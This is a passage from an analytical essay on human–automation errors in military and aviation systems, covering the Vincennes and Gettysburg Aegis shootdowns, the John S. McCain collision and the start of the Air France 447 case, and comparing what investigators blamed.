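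His argument explains less of the F/A-18's loss. He concedes that the false missile track fits normal accidents theory, since it came from an interaction between radars that would have been hard to find during development. One can still blame the design for part of what followed. If the automatic mode had given operators a simple way to hold fire on a doubtful track, commanders might not have needed to keep the launchers on standby to prevent mistaken firing. But the contractor did not write the standby procedure or give the order. The Army itself also chose to rely on the automatic mode after 1991, to shorten training and to staff key posts with inexperienced people.

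Ding and Hawley disagree less than their emphasis suggests. Hawley also criticises the waterfall process, but Ding takes much of his evidence on Patriot from Hawley's reports and an interview with him, so their agreement does not amount to two independent findings. In practice, Ding regards better operators as a late remedy for risk that has already entered the system, while Hawley thinks even a well-designed system will need expert crews, because situations its software cannot handle will sometimes arise.

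Ding tests his theory on three accidents and one success. The software in all three accidents came from a waterfall process, but so did most other military software, including systems that never had a serious accident. To show that the process raises the risk, he would need to compare accident rates under different development methods. The success is a planning tool that Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software unit, developed with frequent feedback from users. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the tool had trouble with the number of flights, and engineers working with its users fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that a failure would have had different consequences, such as an aircraft taking off without refuelling support and having to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers.

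## Aegis warships: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Gettysburg in 2024

Aegis is the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. It links a radar, computers, displays and missiles so that one ship can track many aircraft and missiles at once and fire at them. It automates about as much as Patriot does, but a larger team supervises it from a room called the combat information centre. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. In 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a jet from the aircraft carrier their ship was protecting.

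### What the computer does and what the crew decides

Aegis creates a track for each object its radar detects, and a sailor or the system must then identify the track as, for example, friendly, unknown or hostile. In manual operation, a sailor uses the object's position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. IFF sends a coded radio question, and a transponder on the aircraft answers it. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft may also appear not to answer if the equipment at either end has failed.

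The captain can hand some of this work to the computer through doctrine statements, which are rules the crew sets in advance for how the computer handles any track that meets certain conditions. "Doctrine" here has a narrower meaning than its usual military one. Kahn and colleagues describe five types of doctrine statement, which leave different tasks to the crew.

| Doctrine statement | What the computer does | What the crew still has to do |
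|---|---|---|
| IFF | Queries tracks inside a chosen area | Interpret the replies |
| Identification | Labels a track from its position, speed, course and IFF reply | Notice a wrong label |
| Drop-Track | Removes tracks that look like clutter, such as weather | Notice if a real object has disappeared |
| Auto SM | Picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew | Decide whether to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at threats that meet set conditions | Stop an engagement that should not happen |

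Auto SM and Auto-Special correspond to Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes. A captain who activates Auto-Special makes most of the firing decision beforehand, when he chooses the conditions. If he sets them too broadly, an aircraft he never meant to attack could meet them, and the crew would have little time to intervene. In both the Vincennes and Gettysburg cases, however, the captain himself decided to fire, and the crews' errors were mistaken beliefs about the aircraft.

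### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

In July 1988 the Vincennes was in the Persian Gulf to protect shipping during the war between Iran and Iraq. An Iraqi jet had attacked the frigate USS Stark the year before, and the Navy had since made clear to its captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Intelligence reports warned of an unusual attack around the 4 July holiday. Iran had also recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield.

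The main source for what followed is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. His team compared witnesses' testimony with data tapes from the ship's computers. The published file also contains comments by two of his superiors, General George Crist of Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Their comments disagree on some important points.

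On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes and another US warship were fighting Iranian small boats. One of the Vincennes's two guns had jammed, so the ship was turning hard to keep the other pointed at the boats. At one point it made a full-rudder turn at 30 knots and heeled sharply. Iran Air Flight 655 then took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai on a course towards the ships. It left 27 minutes late, when no airline departure was scheduled.

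The decision to fire came about seven minutes after the ship first detected the airliner. A sailor responsible for identifying aircraft queried the new track and received a reply in Mode II with the code 1100. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s were using this code, so he announced that the track was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the room challenged the identification.

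Captain Will Rogers learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he fired. The crew radioed repeated warnings on military and international distress frequencies and got no answer. Rogers asked for permission to fire once the aircraft was 20 miles away. His air defence adviser urged him to fire at that range, but he waited. The ship had detected none of the radar signals he would have expected from a fighter. Once the aircraft came within about ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide, and he had just heard that it was descending and speeding up. He ordered the crew to fire, and two missiles destroyed the airliner.

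According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw a steady climb and no F-14 emissions, and judged instead that the contact was an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that the Aegis radar on the Vincennes gave its crew a better picture than he had. It did, but he wrongly inferred that the crew had read it correctly.

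### What the tapes recorded

The tapes showed that the sensors had worked. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Fogarty's findings with Crowe's first public account and found that Crowe had misstated the airliner's speed, its route and whether it was climbing or descending. The crew had made similar errors.

| | What investigators established | What the crew reported or believed |
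|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the captain fired | Descending rapidly |
| IFF | The main radar system held only a Mode III reply, which does not mark an aircraft as military | Mode II, code 1100, so an F-14 |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, three or four miles from its centre | Off its route and turning to attack |
| Speed | 400 to 475 miles per hour | 450 knots (about 518 miles per hour) and rising |

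The Mode II reply was probably real but came from another aircraft. To query a track, the operator placed a marker called a range gate over its location, and the equipment picked up replies from there. The range gate did not follow the track, so the operator had to move it by hand as the airliner flew away from Bandar Abbas. He left it over Bandar Abbas, a set-up error of the kind Bainbridge described. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield. The ship received it only once.

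The altitude reports are harder to explain. Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away. After that, the sailor serving as tactical information coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own display should have shown a steady climb. He repeated this over the command circuit whenever he could, worried that the officers were absorbed in the boats and forgetting the aircraft. Witnesses said he was shouting by the end.

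Rogers relied on his air defence adviser to evaluate such reports, and the adviser passed them on without checking the display in front of him. He later told investigators that he had been reacting to people he knew to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them". Because he relied on his colleagues rather than the machine's data, this was not automation bias.

Rogers had moved his best air defence officer to the seat beside him so that the information reaching him would be filtered, and a less experienced officer took over the old job of coordinating the air defence team. Crist thought the change removed a second check on the operators' reports, although he accepted that Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen this from earlier drills.

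### The official explanation

Fogarty's team asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist because the testimony and the tapes differed so widely. The two specialists attributed the coordinator's behaviour to fatigue, combat stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening may reject information that does not fit and misperceive other information so that it does. The coordinator had no doubt that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking F-14 might be expected to descend.

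Some evidence besides the error itself supports this. The F-14 label, the holiday warning and the unanswered radio calls all came before the first report of a descent, and both the coordinator and the adviser testified that they believed an F-14 was approaching. But the two medical specialists reached Bahrain after the formal hearing had ended and were explaining a mistake that investigators already knew about. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's account, but investigators could not establish whether they had reached it independently. They might have misread the data for the same reason or just heard him.

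Crist and Crowe also disagreed on how much the error mattered. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal" and gave the adviser a letter of censure that carried no formal punishment. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have settled the issue, since a climbing aircraft nine miles away could still have attacked. He argued that without the F-14 label the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would have treated it much the same way. He recommended withdrawing the letter, and the Secretary of Defense did so.

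Rogers's earlier behaviour gives some support to Crist. At 20 miles he held fire because one expected sign of a fighter was missing. A correct report that the aircraft was climbing would have given him another reason to wait, although he had little time left. Crowe is more persuasive about the label. The crew began by assuming that an unknown aircraft was hostile, so they would treat an airliner that did not answer the radio as hostile unless something showed that it was harmless.

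### Did the displays invite the error?

Crowe concluded that Aegis had performed as designed and that its makers had never claimed it could identify types of aircraft. His finding contradicts Kahn and colleagues, who write that the system identified the airliner as civilian. Aegis recorded data that fitted an airliner, but a person had to conclude from the data that the aircraft was one.

The displays made that harder than necessary. Rogers and his senior officers followed the battle on four large screens, each 42 inches square, which showed a track's position, course and speed but not its current altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on a smaller display at each console. Rogers did not normally use his because he thought his operators were better trained to read theirs. Crowe recommended showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and redesigning the displays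 to separate crucial information from the rest.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding recounts that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the Aegis contractor RCA, had asked for something similar in the mid-1970s. Jaffe, who had served on ships with older systems, wanted the display to show how fast altitude was changing, but he argued with his boss about it and lost. Without that indicator, operators had to work out the trend by comparing readings taken at different times. An operator glancing at the display might also have mistaken the aircraft's range, which was falling as it approached, for its altitude.

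A later reconstruction by a naval officer, Captain Kristen Dotterway, suggests a more specific problem, the reuse of a track number. The Vincennes had first called the airliner track 4474, while the Sides had called it 4131. When Aegis matched both tracks to the same aircraft, it kept 4131 and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. Rogers then asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

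The Naval History and Heritage Command presents this as what happened, while Ding treats it as possible. If it did happen, whoever reported the descent correctly read data for the wrong aircraft and need not have imagined anything. This explanation also weakens Crist's criticism of the adviser, because looking at the display would have corrected him only if it was showing track 4131. But investigators believed that the coordinator's own display showed the climb, and the swapped number alone does not explain why he was so sure the aircraft was an F-14 or why nobody questioned the label. Stress and expectation may have made a confusing display more dangerous, since a crew that expects a descent is unlikely to ask whether the number belongs to another aircraft.

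The explanations call for different remedies. If the track number caused the error, Aegis needed to warn operators whenever it reassigned one, and better stress training might have achieved little. If expectation was the main cause, the crew needed practice in challenging a shared belief. Richard Pew, testifying to Congress for the American Psychological Association, partly blamed a design process in which engineers decide what to automate before anyone has studied how operators will perform with the system.

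Realistic practice was also scarce. Three weeks after the shootdown, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a review of Aegis testing. Its staff did the interviews before the accident, so hindsight bias cannot have shaped what they heard. According to Ding, tests took place on ranges where threats could come only from predictable areas, and crews could tell that an attack was about to begin when they saw aircraft leaving the area. A crew could therefore do well without having to decide whether an unknown aircraft was a threat.

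### Training teams to decide under stress

Crist had suggested that the Navy study how stress affects command teams on complex ships and measure human performance in its battle simulations. During the 1990s the Navy ran a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers tried new displays and several kinds of training, including gradual exposure to stress, practice in other team members' jobs and structured debriefings in which a team identified its own errors.

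In one TADMUS experiment, which Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty published in 1999, teams of naval officers fought simulated air defence battles before and after training. Some teams learned to recognise signs of stress in one another and to change how they worked when the workload rose, chiefly by volunteering information before being asked. In one version of the training, the leader also gave short, regular summaries of the situation. Afterwards, the trained teams performed better than they had before, and better than a control group that had not received the training.

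This is better evidence than most accident investigations have for their recommendations, because it includes a comparison group. But it measured performance in a simulator, and it would be much harder to show that the method reduces wrongful shootdowns at sea. The Vincennes case also suggests a limit to the method, because the coordinator constantly volunteered information that was wrong. A team that shares its beliefs more efficiently will spread false ones as fast as true ones unless someone also checks them against the data.

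### The Gettysburg fires on its own carrier's jets

In December 2024 the Gettysburg was the air defence commander for the group of ships around the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthi movement in Yemen had been attacking ships there with drones and missiles. The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its investigation a year later, and news organisations have published long extracts.

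*Five minutes of chaos* in Air Force Times (2025) gives the investigation's sequence of events. The group launched strikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. universal time on 21 December. The air defence commander had not fully approved the air wing's defence briefing beforehand, and not every unit involved had received it. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., the Gettysburg lost Link 16, the data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions. The Houthis struck back sooner than the group expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend it. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to express concern.

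As the jets returned to the carrier, observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Their systems showed two F/A-18s as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the ship's crew mistook the first for an anti-ship cruise missile. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. the ship fired a missile at each jet. The first jet's crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second jet's crew accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

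On the carrier, the group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on what others had identified as a missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer overseeing the fight for the carrier group, did not give an order to hold or cease fire until almost five minutes later. The Gettysburg had fired both missiles well before then, so the delay did not cause the loss of the first jet, but it left other aircraft at risk.

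### A fault that the next watch did not know about

The investigation found that the ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks. In extracts published in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, crew members said that old IFF information stayed on the screen and that replies in Mode 5, the encrypted military mode, did not appear. IFF information also failed to match tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines radar data from several ships. Link 16 had also deteriorated noticeably.

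Some of the crew therefore knew about the faults but did not report them properly up the chain of command. The sailors on duty during the shootdown had taken over the watch while the jets were returning and did not know that IFF was not working (The Washington Times, 2025). Investigators attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were functioning.

A sailor who does not know that IFF is broken will treat a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, when it is actually uninformative. In Reason's terms, the people who failed to pass on the fault may have had a lapse, while those who believed the display made a mistake that was reasonable given what they had been told. A standard operating procedure could address this by requiring the outgoing watch to list every faulty system before handing over. The published extracts do not show whether the Gettysburg had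 such a procedure and ignored it.

The ship had also kept its radar coverage reduced until shortly before the engagements so that its helicopter could land safely, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. Investigators still found that the crew should have known from several pieces of information that the jets were friendly.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in early 2025, before the investigation came out. His Station HYPO article, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, relied on people he described as knowing parts of the story. He wrote that one operator on the Gettysburg had received a friendly IFF reply from the jet and that another had recognised its radar. The second operator apparently reported this by pressing a button, but a software fault delayed the message. Eyer also claimed that the Navy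 delivered the software with serious faults and did not tell the crew about them.

Officials later confirmed parts of this, telling reporters that Aegis software had several risky defects and that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. An August analysis from the think tank CAPSS (2026) also says that the Gettysburg deployed with known problems in IFF, Link 16 and the cooperative radar network. But the published findings do not confirm Eyer's claim that individual operators had correctly identified the jet. If the operators had, better equipment alone would not have saved it, because someone would still have needed to speak loudly enough to stop the captain.

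### What the Navy blamed

The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too few chances for the cruiser and the carrier group to train together, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that subordinates speak up, and keep speaking up, when they think a superior is about to make a mistake.

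The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A member of the group's staff told investigators that he would have liked to sail together for longer than two days at a time. He said they had completed exercises and moved on without a chance to find out what did not work and try something else. This resembles the Army's habit of testing Patriot crews on separate tasks, although the skill missing here involved several ships and an air wing.

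Investigators criticised the captain most heavily. They found that his decision to fire was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him, that he had lost track of what was happening and that his team could not help him regain that understanding. They also held that he could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and the crew's proficiency beforehand. The Navy replaced him about a month after the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk in the group. The Navy withheld the names of other people it had disciplined and how it had disciplined them.

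This is a stricter standard than Crowe applied to Rogers. Crowe asked whether firing was reasonable given what the captain believed, and he accepted that a commander has to rely on his team. The Gettysburg investigators asked what the captain could have known. Rogers also made the wrong decision by their standard, because his ship had recorded the airliner's climb. The Gettysburg's captain might have had a defence under Crowe's standard, if his team told him that a cruise missile was approaching and he had no time to check. The difference between the verdicts therefore reflects the standards the Navy applied as much as the captains' performance.

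Officials said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis defects and had started 15 training initiatives, but they gave no measurements of error rates before and after these changes. The Navy can test the software repair by checking whether IFF replies reach the screen. Testing whether sailors now interrupt their captain more readily would be harder and would require exercises in which the captain is confidently wrong.

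### Did the Army trust machines and the Navy trust people?

Kahn and colleagues published their comparison for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg fired. They argue that the Army and Navy ran similar systems very differently. The Army's guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, which they call a bias towards the system. The Navy assigned several qualified people to identify each track, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and its training stressed their personal responsibility. They call this a bias towards the human.

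The Vincennes fits this description well. The crew ignored correct data and believed one another. The CSET paper uses the case to argue that relying on people does not remove the risk of a disaster, and the adviser's testimony supports that argument even more directly than the paper's own evidence.

The Gettysburg fits only in part. A captain made the decision, as the Navy's approach would require. But Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators found people throughout the chain of command had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology and had failed to voice concerns. This sounds much like what the Army Research Laboratory found among Patriot crews. The article paraphrases a redacted document, so it cannot show how widespread this overreliance was, but it fits the finding that the crew wrongly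 believed IFF and Link 16 were working.

The argument that the Gettysburg's crew was uninformed rather than biased gives CSET's contrast only partial support. A sailor who has never heard about a fault has some reason to trust the equipment, but this applies more to the new watch than to the people who knew about the failures and did not report them. The argument also does not explain why the crew gave so little weight to the other signs that the jets were friendly.

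A 1991 Navy training manual, which CSET quotes as evidence of healthy scepticism, contains another explanation. It warned that IFF equipment might be working improperly and advised sending aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. But if time was short, it said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew could take the warning about IFF seriously and still fire on a friendly jet, because the rule was to treat a contact as an enemy if there was no time to check. The Vincennes crew had started from a similar assumption about their unknown aircraft. It is unclear whether the Gettysburg's crew had learned this rule, but Eyer says the group had orders that night to shoot down anything it had not positively identified as friendly.

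CSET's contrast between the Army and the Navy probably describes their written guidance better than it predicts how a crew will behave. Its evidence is mainly manuals and a few accidents, and the Navy's two shootdowns happened 36 years apart with different equipment and crews. A stronger test would give Army and Navy crews the same mixture of correct and false tracks, then count how often each crew overruled the machine and how often the crew was right to overrule it.

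## The destroyer John S. McCain and its touchscreen steering controls

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned left across the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten of the destroyer's sailors. Its steering and engines had not failed. Unlike the Patriot and Aegis crews, who misidentified aircraft, the sailors on the McCain's bridge lost track of which console was steering their own ship.

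The U.S. Navy published its account, *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, about ten weeks later. It withheld two other investigations to protect the government in lawsuits, so the public version may not contain everything the Navy had found. The NTSB published an independent account, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019). The two reports agree on most of what happened but differ on the causes.

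### How control could move

In 2016 the Navy replaced the ship's traditional steering controls with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS), built around touchscreens. A sailor at the helm could steer and set the speed. A second sailor at the lee helm, the station next to the helm, could take over either job. An emergency station near the stern, called aft steering, could also take control of the rudders.

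In the normal, computer-assisted mode, control of the steering passed from one station to another only when sailors at both acknowledged the transfer. In backup manual mode, any station could take control without the other's agreement. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, explain that this allowed sailors to steer from elsewhere if an attack destroyed the bridge.

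The McCain's crew controlled thrust separately from steering and had to transfer control of the two propeller shafts one at a time. The two throttles were normally "ganged", so that moving one on the screen also moved the other, but a transfer could unlink them.

The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had chosen backup manual mode at 4:36 that morning. The system had raised 63 alerts that month, mostly about steering and mostly false alarms, and he had stopped trusting its automated functions in busy waters. Parasuraman and Riley would call this disuse. His choice also removed the requirement that two people agree to a transfer of steering control. According to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a digest of the NTSB's report, Sanchez told the board that backup manual gave more direct communication with the steering and that other captains preferred it too.

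### Three minutes and nineteen seconds

At about 5:19, Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course and adjust the speed at the same time. He ordered the crew to move speed control to the lee helm. Steering also moved to the lee helm, and nobody noticed. The times below come from the Navy's timeline.

| Time | Event | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | Steering passes to the lee helm and the rudders centre | 199 |
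| 5:20:47 | Control of the port (left) shaft passes to the lee helm | 191 |
| About 5:21 | The helmsman reports that he has lost steering | About 180 |
| 5:22:04 | Control of the starboard (right) shaft passes to the lee helm | 114 |
| 5:22:07 | The port shaft slows but the starboard shaft does not | 111 |
| 5:22:45 | The second-in-command notices that the ship is slowing too little | 73 |
| 5:23:01 | Aft steering takes control | 57 |
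| 5:23:16 | Control returns to the helm | 42 |
| 5:23:24 | The crew match the throttles | 34 |
| 5:23:27 | Aft steering takes control again | 31 |
| 5:23:58 | The ships collide | 0 |

The helmsman had been holding a few degrees of right rudder to counter the current. When the rudders centred, the ship began to drift left. He moved the wheel, and nothing happened. His screen showed which station had control, but in a small box of green text. After a month of steering alerts, it was reasonable to guess that the steering had really failed.

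The crew then responded as if the equipment had broken. They switched to the spare steering units and sent sailors to aft steering. The first step in the written emergency procedure was to press a red override button at the helm, which would have brought steering back there. According to Soule, the helmsman thought the button would send control to aft steering. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the ship's safe navigation, told him to skip that step because she believed the system was already in backup manual mode. This was mode confusion, since the system had changed to computer-assisted mode when steering moved to the lee helm. The NTSB concluded that pressing the button would probably have prevented the collision.

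The centred rudder had started the ship turning left, and the order to slow down made it turn faster. The lee helmsman reduced the port throttle, unaware that the starboard one no longer moved with it. The starboard propeller stayed at the setting for 20 knots, and the stronger push on that side swung the bow further left. The uneven thrust roughly doubled the rate of turn. By the Navy's figures, it rose from about 0.25 degrees a second before the port shaft slowed to 0.54 when the crew matched the throttles 77 seconds later. (The Navy's narrative gives 68 seconds.)

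Sanchez remembered staring at an indicator that showed the rudders at zero while the ship veered left. The propeller displays showed the cause, and NTSB investigators aboard a similar destroyer could see those displays from almost anywhere on the bridge. But the officers were looking for a steering fault, so they had little reason to check them.

In the last minute before the collision, steering control shifted between stations three times in 26 seconds. Miller and colleagues report that a sailor on the bridge pressed the red button to send control aft, but this took control away from the sailors there. The same misunderstanding had earlier kept the helmsman from using the button when it would have helped. The sailor at aft steering also took control without checking his console, which was set to 33 degrees of left rudder, so the rudders briefly swung the wrong way. The NTSB thought the crew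 could still have avoided the tanker about 30 seconds before impact, according to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'*.

Nobody has established who moved steering control between consoles. The three sailors at the consoles all denied doing it. Both inquiries ruled out a malfunction after studying the system's logs, and the NTSB judged that someone at the lee helm had probably taken control by mistake. That is the best explanation, but investigators reached it by elimination.

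### What the two inquiries blamed

PassageMaker reprinted all 27 of the NTSB's findings. The table sets the main ones beside the Navy's.

| | The Navy's 2017 report | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Several watchstanders lacked basic knowledge of the steering system, and so did the people responsible for training them | Training did not ensure that the crew could transfer steering and thrust |
| Written procedures | No finding on the console instructions | Instructions did not explain how to transfer control between stations |
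| Operating mode | Explains the effect of backup manual but does not fault the choice | Backup manual contributed to the accident |
| Fatigue | No finding for the McCain | Watchstanders were acutely fatigued, above all the lee helmsman |
| Supervision | The captain rejected advice to bring in a specialist team earlier, and senior officers did not question his order | The Navy failed to oversee the ship's training, procedures and rest |
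| Design | Describes the controls but does not fault them | The touchscreen design made the errors more likely |

The Navy's report focuses mostly on what happened aboard the ship. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which led to inadequate training and procedures. It listed the bridge team's loss of awareness and failure to follow the emergency procedure as contributing factors.

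Staffing the bridge fully also conflicted with letting the crew sleep. The Navy thought a collision would have been unlikely if Sanchez had called the specialist team, which has extra ship-handling qualifications, before entering the strait. Miller and colleagues report that he delayed the call to give his sailors another hour of rest. His concern was justified, since the 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours of sleep in the previous day. Fatigue probably slowed their reactions, but more sleep would not have corrected their beliefs about the red button.

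The Navy's position shifted. A wider review, released a day after the collision report, acknowledged "known vulnerabilities" in how the IBNS transferred steering and thrust. A later lessons sheet, Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, covers the console's design, the transfer procedures and fatigue. But in 2019 a Navy spokesman blamed human error compounded by "complacency" and indifference. Complacency fits the ship's casual approach to qualifying its sailors, but it fits poorly with the captain, who had distrusted the system for months.

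Sanchez pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty after the Navy dropped a homicide charge. The chief petty officer who trained sailors on the console also pleaded guilty to dereliction. He told the judge that he had received 30 minutes to an hour of instruction on it.

### Qualified on a different ship

The lee helmsman and his immediate supervisor had come on loan from the cruiser Antietam, which did not have the IBNS. Sanchez signed the supervisor's qualification on the day the supervisor arrived, before the man had used the McCain's bridge equipment at sea. The lee helmsman qualified soon after joining. The ship's checklist did not require either man to show that he could transfer control between stations.

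A sailor who can hold a course on one ship can usually do so on another, because the compass and the orders are the same. But he has to learn on each ship which menu transfers steering control and what happens to the throttles afterwards. In calm water he may never need to know this, so he can stand watch for weeks without anyone noticing that he doesn't.

Experience on another ship with the IBNS might not have been enough either. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* found that the consoles and software varied from ship to ship. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis said in USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) that no Navy specification covered bridge design. Rear Admiral Lorin Selby wanted information such as the ship's heading to appear in the same place on every screen, so that sailors would not have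 to hunt for it.

Moving between ships explains only part of the crew's confusion. The helmsman had joined the Navy that February and learned to steer on the McCain itself, and he misunderstood the red button too.

### What the Navy changed

After the collision, the Navy sent every destroyer instructions warning that crews could transfer control by accident or lose track of where it was. The instructions also required captains to assign steering and speed to different sailors whenever they used the IBNS. Sanchez had ordered the same arrangement, but in heavy traffic and with a crew that had barely practised it. Starting the watch this way avoids a risky transfer later, but it requires an extra sailor, which reduces the staffing savings that had made the system attractive. The Navy has not published counts of accidental transfers before and after the rule.

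In autumn 2018 the Navy began requiring captains to certify that their crews could transfer the controls. A signature is weak evidence of this, since Sanchez had signed the qualifications of sailors who could not reliably do so. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) recommended a stricter standard, in which each sailor demonstrates every function. It also recommended written steps for transferring control and ganging the throttles, and computer-assisted steering except in emergencies. Inspectors can easily check that the written steps exist, but they would need a drill to find out whether sailors can follow them in three minutes.

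The Navy also issued a fatigue policy, and an outside body, the Government Accountability Office, checked the results. Its survey of officers found that more than 60% slept five hours or less during a deployment and only 14% got the recommended seven hours or more, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Most officers were still short of sleep, but without comparable figures from before the policy, one cannot tell whether sleep had improved.

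The best-known change was the return to physical throttles. In a Navy survey, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The Navy planned the first installation for summer 2020 and, by late 2019, intended to refit 32 destroyers over seven years and simplify their touchscreens. *Machine Failing* criticizes the redesign because Ding found no evidence that users would help with it. The survey provided some user input, but it didn't show how sailors would use a prototype or whether they would make fewer errors with mechanical controls. A simulator trial could test this by giving crews on both types of console the same order to transfer control, then measuring how often the throttles separated and how quickly someone noticed.

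It would take a long time without collisions to show whether the Navy's changes worked. The first destroyer with the IBNS sailed in 2011, six years before the accident. If such a collision happened on average once in six years, the chance of none in the next six would be about 37% even if the Navy had changed nothing.

### Where training would have been enough

Better training alone might have prevented this collision. The crew needed to know what the red button did, but many of them thought it did the opposite. Pressing it required no diagnosis, and a crew can drill a single action until it is automatic. If the helmsman had pressed it at 5:21, he would have regained steering with nearly three minutes left. Sanchez would then probably have had no reason to slow the ship, and the separated throttles would have done no harm.

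Training does less to prevent the accidental transfer that came first, because skilled people still touch the wrong item on a menu. Requiring a second person to confirm each transfer would catch most of these slips. The McCain's computer-assisted mode already required this, so the Navy could restore the safeguard by ordering crews to use that mode. But captains had stopped using it because they distrusted the automation, and they will be tempted to stop again unless someone fixes the false alarms.

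The case for redesign is strongest for the throttles. The technical manual did not explain how to gang them, and the operating procedures did not warn that some actions would separate them. In a passage quoted by Task & Purpose, the NTSB called the separate transfer of each shaft "unnecessarily complex" and criticised the lack of tactile feedback. With physical levers, a sailor can see and feel when the two are out of line. But physical throttles would not have stopped steering from moving to the wrong station, so they do not replace the changes to procedures and screens.

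After building a replica of the console, ProPublica doubted that any amount of training could have been adequate. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the McCain's crew had received too little training for the accident to show whether a good course would have been enough. Other destroyers had used the system for years without a major accident, although technicians sometimes disabled the touchscreen to prevent accidental rudder changes. Training would still be difficult, because the sailors at the helm are often the least experienced on the ship and the Navy would have to retrain each new arrival on that ship's version of the console.

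## Air France 447 and the training of airline pilots to fly without automation

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Its pilots had much better training than the sailors on the McCain's bridge. They held all the required licences, and within the previous six months both copilots had practised in a simulator for the failure that began the accident, a loss of reliable airspeed readings.

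The main source is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigation bureau. The BEA investigates accidents to improve safety, not to assign blame. Searchers took 23 months to recover the flight recorders, which lay with the wreckage at a depth of 3,900 metres. The recorders held the pilots' words and control movements but not everything on the pilots' displays, so parts of the BEA's account are inference.

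### From a blocked probe to a stall

An airliner measures its speed through pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. The autopilot needs these readings, as do the computers that use the pilots' stick movements to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. On the A330, these computers normally follow a set of rules called normal law, which stops a pilot from pulling the aircraft into a stall. If the speed readings disagree, the computers can switch to alternate law. The pilots can still fly the aircraft, but the version that took effect on Flight 447 does not protect against stalling.

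A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes so steep that the wing loses much of its lift. This can happen with both engines running normally, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. At cruising altitude, the normal angle of attack is only slightly below the one that sets off the stall warning.

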